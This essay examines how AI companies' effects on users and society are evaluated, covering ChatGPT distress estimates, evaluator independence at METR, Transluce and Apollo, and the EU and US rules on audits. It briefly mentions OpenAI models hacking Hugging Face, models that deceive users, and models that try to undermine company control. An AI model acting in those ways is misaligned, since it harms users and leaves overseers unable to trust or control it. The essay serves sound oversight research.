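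People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. Voice at first seemed better for people than text, but its advantage faded among heavy users.

The trial gives better evidence about voice than about heavy use. The researchers randomly assigned participants to speak or type, so a difference between those groups probably came from the product. But participants decided how long to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made some of them lonely, but lonely people may also have used it for longer. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show how they would have felt without it.

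### More than a million people a week

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. Earlier that month, Sam Altman said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so even a very small share of them is many people.

| What users' conversations contained | Share of weekly users | People per week |
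|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI described these figures as initial estimates and warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect. As with Clio, small labelling errors have large effects, since wrongly flagging one user in every thousand would add 800,000 people to a row of the table. The weekly figures also do not show how many people are affected in a year. For conversations about suicide, the annual figure must be between 1.2 million, if the same people write every week, and about 62 million, if different people do so each week. OpenAI could narrow this range using its own records.

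Even an accurate count would not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many people consider suicide without using a chatbot. In a 2023 US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI's figure is not directly comparable because it covers a single week and users worldwide, but any product with 800 million users will have many suicidal people among them. ChatGPT might persuade some of them to call a friend and make others feel worse, and the share in the table could be the same whichever effect was larger.

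OpenAI also tested its model's answers in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. More than 170 clinicians helped, though those who graded answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The test is a useful evaluation of the model, and the improvement may well have helped people, but confirming that would require data on what happened to them after their conversations.

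### Independent studies of chatbots and mental health

Researchers outside the companies have begun to study users' health, but usually without seeing their conversations with AI. Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 20,000 American adults for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). People who used AI every day had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than people who did not use it. The survey measured AI use and mood at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

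In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, they report that the notes of a few dozen patients suggested a chatbot had made their condition worse, often by reinforcing a delusion. There may be many more such patients, because doctors write about chatbots only if the subject comes up. The risk cannot be calculated from the notes, because they do not show how many of the 54,000 used chatbots without trouble. OpenAI, by contrast, knows how much people use ChatGPT but does not know their diagnoses.

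### Linking conversations to health records

Denmark would be a good place to combine company data with medical records, because it keeps national health registers. Users who agreed could let OpenAI send researchers a summary of their use, including how often they talked at night, how often they mentioned suicide and which version of the model answered. The researchers could match this to hospital visits, diagnoses and prescriptions from before and after each person started using ChatGPT. They would also need records from other chatbots, in case people switched.

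Companies often release a new version of an AI model to some users before others. If OpenAI chose the first group at random, researchers could compare the two groups' health over the following months to see whether the new version caused any difference. It would be wrong to withhold a version that the company already knew was safer, but often it does not know which of two versions is better for people in distress.

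Such a study would have to be enormous, because the worst outcomes are rare. If 4 in 10,000 users of one version went to hospital for self-harm in a year, and 3 in 10,000 users of the other, a standard formula gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.0004 + 0.0003) / (0.0004 − 0.0003)² ≈ 550,000

The trial with MIT, which had 981 participants, could measure loneliness but was too small to detect an effect this small. Detecting it would take more than a million participants, whom only a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit, and data on what happened to them, which only hospitals could provide. Even a study of that size might miss the people it most needed to reach, because people in a crisis may be less willing than others to share medical records with researchers.

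## How independent are evaluators whom companies let in?

Nobody could link ChatGPT conversations to hospital records unless OpenAI agreed to take part, and OpenAI could attach conditions to its agreement. An invited evaluator can be free in one respect and tightly restricted in another, so it helps to ask about each condition separately:

1. Who selects the evaluator?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the evaluator see?
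4. Who sets the questions?
5. Who can redact or delay the report?
6. Who can end the arrangement?

A company's choice of evaluator can bias a report even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten competent evaluators would give estimates ranging from 2% to 8% for the chance of a serious failure. A company that knows their past work can hire the one who would say 2% and get that estimate without asking her to change anything.

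Evaluators have different rules about whose money they accept. METR is funded mainly by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, although the companies give it a lot of free use of their models. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. METR therefore does not need the companies' money, but it still needs their permission to see anything private. Transluce, another nonprofit, accepts employees' gifts. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, but many probably own shares in a company that Transluce may evaluate.

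Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would have some interest in favourable findings even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

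Limited access can leave even a well-funded evaluator unsure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for the tests to show the limit of its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to be more confident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model also come too late. OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face because of problems that arose much earlier in development.

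Companies have often controlled publication too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing. Anything they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute in a 2025 survey that it had the final say over which material from outside reports went into its system cards.

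### The study of Facebook and the 2020 election

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, asked outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. It agreed not to block any paper because of its findings, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance.

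Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the usual feed, ordered by an algorithm. The experiment lasted about three months and included more than 20,000 people on each platform. People with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation.

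Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's outside observer, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for later projects. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics relied on them to explain what data existed. Researchers can't request data they don't know about, and a company has little reason to tell them about it.

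The following year, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) challenged the experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running, and they estimated that these changes had cut the share of misinformation in people's feeds by at least 24%. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

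Suppose that 100 of the posts someone sees in a month would normally come from untrustworthy sources, that the emergency changes reduce this to 76, and that a newest-first feed would show 90. In the experiment, the newest-first feed would look worse by 14 posts, although it is better than the normal algorithm by 10.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had already warned in the paper that a different algorithm or period might give different results. Meta said that it had announced its election measures publicly. *Science* published the criticism and the reply, and did not retract the paper. The problem can arise without any deception, because the academics controlled their paper but not Meta's changes to Facebook. Future agreements could require the company to log every change to the product during a study, and to give researchers the log before they write up their results.

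### METR reviews a survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low. The company focused on AI research, the field it knows best. The model scored so high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the results were inconclusive, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that survey closely.

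The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

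Five of the sixteen at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people who give worrying answers is also a poor way to correct mistakes. If three people accidentally overstate the model's ability and three understate it, the company will correct the first three but not the other three.

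METR also objected to the wording. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading above the key question mentioned abilities "we don't expect to see". The sample of 16 was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random group of that size would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

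METR's broadest objection was that AI could speed up research enormously without fully replacing researchers. It could, for example, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Anthropic had argued only that full automation was not close, so the objection would apply even to a perfect survey.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own test results, and by then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its report did not contain enough evidence to support it.

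METR expected only small corrections from Anthropic. The original report said that none of the five participants thought the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to acknowledge the missing answer and to describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. The problems with the survey's answer options, wording and small sample would remain unless Anthropic ran a better survey.

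METR published these criticisms although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and it had let METR tell people that a review was under way. That permission is a useful protection because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

### Silent exits and good relations

METR gave companies more privacy in a pilot it ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company showed METR its most capable internal models and private information about how it used AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements. But they could remove private information from it, and METR mentioned a removal only when it thought the removal mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

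A company could also withdraw without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the release of its information. If five companies joined such a project and the one with the worst results left, readers would see four fairly reassuring cases and not know there had been a fifth. An agreement to name every company that joins would prevent this, though some companies might then refuse to join.

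METR explained that it had offered these terms because its work depends on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". This dependence affected the design of the pilot and also smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although some risks can be seen only by comparing them.

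METR stands by its conclusions, and because it was candid about the pressure not to offend companies, readers can allow for it. But METR felt the need to be careful even though it refuses the companies' money, which suggests that changing how evaluators are funded won't be enough to make them independent. Evaluators would feel less of this pressure if companies could not exclude them.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

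In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got office space at the company and use of its equipment and internal tools.

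*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but the company kept a right to require narrow redactions. The change did not apply to work already under way, such as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who had agreed their terms before the announcement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it did not redact anything.

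The new terms faced a harder test in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

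A company that has found a way to double the speed of its research can reasonably withhold the details, because publishing them might make the whole industry more dangerous. But an assessment of how fast research is going relies on such details, so even a narrow right to redact can remove most of the evidence. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's choice among them.

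The agreement did allow METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. METR also listed, in general terms, which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A second evaluator could help by reading the same unredacted material and publishing its own conclusion. If the two disagreed, the public would at least know that the evidence was ambiguous.

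METR still reached one conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be one. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's November reviews weaken the suspicion that it would simply approve whatever Anthropic did, but they do not resolve Gyges's other main objection, that Anthropic could take away any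 authority METR has over it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations have different tasks and terms, so describing them as one programme is misleading.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an evaluator's terms. It describes a six-week visit, due to start in early December, to study how well OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve each member of its staff. The team can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the written reasoning the models produce before they answer.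 It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove private information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that are in use only inside the company. The public report could therefore omit important findings, such as that an internal model deceives its users when the released models do not. The complete version will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers will know what Transluce found. The committee can also hear complaints about access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

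Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer visit, in which six people will study over four months whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. According to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

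Employees may not be able to speak freely to outside evaluators. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a private worry about her manager would probably stay away. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

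METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. It is awkward for Goodfire to report independently on a company that might buy it, even if Goodfire doesn't want to sell.

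Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. It still improves on OpenAI's contracts of a year before, which required written approval for any publication. But the short visits create a new pressure, because Transluce will be finishing its first report while it waits for the details of a fuller assessment that it and OpenAI intend to arrange in early 2027.

### The comparison with bank examiners

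Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US government agency, keeps examiners at the biggest national banks all year. Much like METR's team at Anthropic, they sit near staff and see private records, but the examiners' authority comes from the law.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Examiners at a large US national bank |
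|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | The government |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Transluce's donors; OpenAI covers computing | The bank, through compulsory fees |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can | A few models and selected records | All the bank's affairs |
| Who sets the questions | METR, within a role that Anthropic defined | The two together, by agreement | The government |
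| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can redact | OpenAI can request redactions | The government, which keeps most findings secret |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | It ends after six weeks | Only a change in the law |

Banks pay for their own supervision, but this does little harm to examiners' independence because a bank can't reduce its fee by complaining about an examiner. Anthropic could also safely pay for its own evaluation if it had to pay a fixed fee into a common fund and someone else picked the evaluator.

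The agency that examines a bank can also order it to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its executives, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination commits a crime. METR can only publish its objections and hope that Anthropic, Anthropic's customers or a government will respond.

The AI evaluators are more open than bank examiners. Bank examination reports are confidential, partly because news of a weak bank could cause a run on it. A bank's customers may never hear of a dispute with its examiners, whereas METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold was public within weeks of METR's team arriving at the company.

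Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Some banks also used to choose their regulator by changing their legal form. The lender Countrywide did this in 2007, moving to an agency that had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress later abolished that agency. AI companies could similarly choose lenient evaluators if a law let them pick from an approved list.

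### Grading the depth of an audit

People use the word "audit" for anything from a week of testing to years of close inspection. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to make such claims easier to compare by developing standards for audits rather than carrying them out.

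*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage co-wrote, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system with limited time and access, much as invited evaluators have usually done. At each higher level, they learn more about the company and take less of what it tells them on trust. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Governments might want that much certainty before relying on an AI treaty.

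The levels describe how thoroughly someone has checked a company, not how safe it is. A careful company with a level 1 audit may be safer than a reckless one with a level 4 audit, but outsiders have less reason to be confident that it is safe. An insurer or a hospital could require a higher level before buying a system for important work, which would give companies a commercial reason to let auditors see more.

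A single grade could also hide, for example, that an auditor with excellent access depends on one company for 80% of its income. A fairer label would give the depth of the audit and then answer the six questions about independence separately. Transluce will report its working conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy.

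In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks much of this talk is premature. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but AI companies rarely make standard safety claims that anyone could check. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If every assessment relies on private evidence and an expert's judgement, other researchers can't find mistakes and improve the methods.

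Auditors can already check some claims easily, such as whether a company ran a test it promised to run, how many people it surveyed and whether it counted their answers correctly. METR found the missing survey answer without needing a settled science of catastrophic risk. Formal audits could reasonably begin with such claims and leave predictions about future models to open scientific debate.

### Few invitations to study society

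The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 studied voters' attitudes, but the new embedded evaluators mostly study models. At OpenAI they will look for deception, sabotage and faults in training. At Anthropic, METR has assessed automated research and the danger of models acting against people's wishes. Accenture's work covers safeguards, attempts to break them, and the models' alignment. In 2025 OpenAI said its independent evaluations covered areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI and scheming models. It consulted doctors and other experts about mental health, but as advisers rather than evaluators.

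There are good reasons for these priorities. An unreleased model that can attack computer networks may do irreversible harm, and only someone inside the company can test it. Data on unemployment comes from payroll records and government surveys, which METR would not get through access to Anthropic. Some of METR's own research on work needed no special access, including a survey of 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed the value of what they produced.

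Even so, an embedded evaluator could answer some questions about society that outsiders can't. It could compare Clio's summaries with a sample of the conversations behind them, or find out whether managers had shelved a study of lonely users. Tom Cunningham, an economist already at METR, could help, though someone else should probably investigate his old team at OpenAI.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would include some social effects in audits, such as addiction to AI and help with self-harm. Auditors would need different staff for this, because someone skilled at detecting a model's lies may not know how to recognise worsening depression. A company that wanted to know about its users' health would have to let in a psychiatrist. Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, whose taxonomy of social impacts many researchers use, said after Anthropic's announcement that evaluators' expertise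 and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

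## What laws and public bodies require and can find out

Companies have invited few outsiders to study their products' effects on society, but governments can require such studies. By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to assess certain risks. The laws differ in which harms they cover, whether anyone outside the company must check the assessment, and how much of it the public can read.

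### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate each model, reduce any "systemic risks" it poses and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if it comes from a model's advanced capabilities and could spread widely. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

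A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks. An appendix gives examples, including harm to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. A company might have to study unemployment, but only if it decides that its model could pose a systemic risk to jobs. The Commission can disagree, though it would need evidence of its own.

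For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must test the model and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. It may skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for an evaluator and found none. The requirement covers tests of the model, so a company could meet it without anyone studying what happened to its users. The Commission's AI Office receives the full reports, and the public gets a summary at most.

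Software that screens job applicants comes under a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses. In 2026 the EU moved to postpone those rules until December 2027. Even then, the company that makes the software will usually check its own compliance.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

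Some information goes only to the state's emergency services office. Every three months a company must summarise the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a very small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the law would not treat them as a catastrophe, because each would be a separate incident. It also would not count 60,000 people losing their jobs to AI, because lost wages are not property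 damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act applies from January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Neither state requires an outsider to check what companies publish. In April 2026 AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute for AI auditing, endorsed an Illinois bill that would require such a check, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

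### Attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and members of both chambers proposed doing so in 2026.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the first proposal in June. Their draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). That is more outside scrutiny than California requires. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI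 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

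### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest of these laws to requiring society-level evaluation. It was written for social media, online shops and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to companies whose services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess how their services might spread illegal content or harm elections, public security, fundamental rights, children, or people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must then reduce the risks, pay an outside firm to audit them, and publish the results. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that if the auditor finds a problem, the company must correct it and document how.

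The first assessments contained few data or measurements and paid little attention to how a product's design creates risk, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*. Later assessments cover more, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that companies now treat generative AI as part of many different harms. Google has added the risks that people will use AI while thinking about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But companies choose how to describe such risks. X discussed fake intimate images mostly as something people make elsewhere, although the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had produced them.

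A Google employee who wants to study unhealthy attachment to chatbots can now point out that her company has told a regulator that such attachment is a risk. But Scott and Jahangir caution that such reports don't address whether users are safe.

### Audits that companies pay for

DSA auditors have more legal protection than most AI evaluators. Their fee cannot depend on the result, they cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and the company must give them access to its data and premises. But as Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Zornetta studied the first audits of 19 services and found that auditors struggled to verify what the companies disclosed, partly because the companies used different formats and measures.

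Three big accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of those 19 audits. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risk. For example, companies must run an extra assessment before launching a feature that could greatly affect a known risk. Auditors told at least three companies to write clearer policies on when to run one, but didn't tell any of those companies that it should have run one before a particular launch.

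X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was much tougher. It found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, advertising and moderation affected risks to society. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data in a separate document, but never provided it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach different conclusions. X hired BDO for its next audit.

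BDO followed its industry group's advice to withhold an opinion where the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence that auditors haven't seen. Auditors had done the same in the first round for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They may be right to worry about contradicting the Commission, but the public then learns least from auditors about the companies already under investigation.

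Changing auditors is not wrong in itself, and some audit laws require it. Some companies also still receive critical audits. Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. A company can replace a critical auditor, as X did, but only two of the 19 services changed auditors between the first and second rounds.

Making auditors more independent would not fix their methods. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used a standard that grew out of financial auditing, which relies on reading documents, interviewing managers and watching procedures at one point in time. These methods suit financial records better than an algorithm that behaves differently for every user. Earlier research cited in the paper found that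 TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok explains its recommendations would have missed that some of the explanations were false.

Solarova and colleagues recommend creating simulated users and recording what the algorithm shows them. Investigators in New Mexico used a similar method when they posed as children on Meta's platforms. An auditor could test a chatbot with simulated teenagers who become more distressed over several weeks. This would show how the chatbot responds, but not how real teenagers feel afterwards.

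Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has so far concentrated on online shopping. By December 2026 the European Commission had imposed €870 million in DSA fines, 86% of it on the Chinese shopping sites AliExpress and Temu, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). On 4 December the Commission began asking the public how well the law works.

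### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest services. One covers public information, such as posts on a social network. The other lets researchers request private data if a national regulator approves them and their project.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing access to public data. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the Commission found that for five months after the duty to provide access began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. It also found that three part-time employees handled the applications and that X accepted 4.7% of them in May 2024. The Commission decided that researchers seeking public data need not belong to a university or live in the EU,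 and that X could not use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from collecting the data automatically.

Researchers have been able to apply for private data since October 2025. Most applications go to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because so many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the conditions for applicants. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, request only what they need, study systemic risks in the EU, and publish the results free of charge.

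By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had not approved any, according to notes Bruns took at a lecture by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). One team that wanted TikTok's data waited about 80 working days and then failed five of the seven conditions, as it recounts in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The regulator wanted more proof of the team's independence and data security, among other things.

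Strict conditions are reasonable when the data may include private messages. But applicants also have to specify data they have never seen. The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 had the same difficulty. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described those published so far as superficial. More detailed catalogues would help every applicant without revealing anything about individual users.

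Some of the earliest requests concern AI's effect on public debate. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, asked Google for internal data on whether AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, take readers away from news sites. In April 2026 Italy's media regulator asked the Commission to investigate the same feature after newspaper publishers complained (Reuters, *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*, 2026). Only Google can see what people read before deciding not to click, though publishers can count their own lost visitors.

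### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that ChatGPT is the first chatbot to come under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission announced the decision on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

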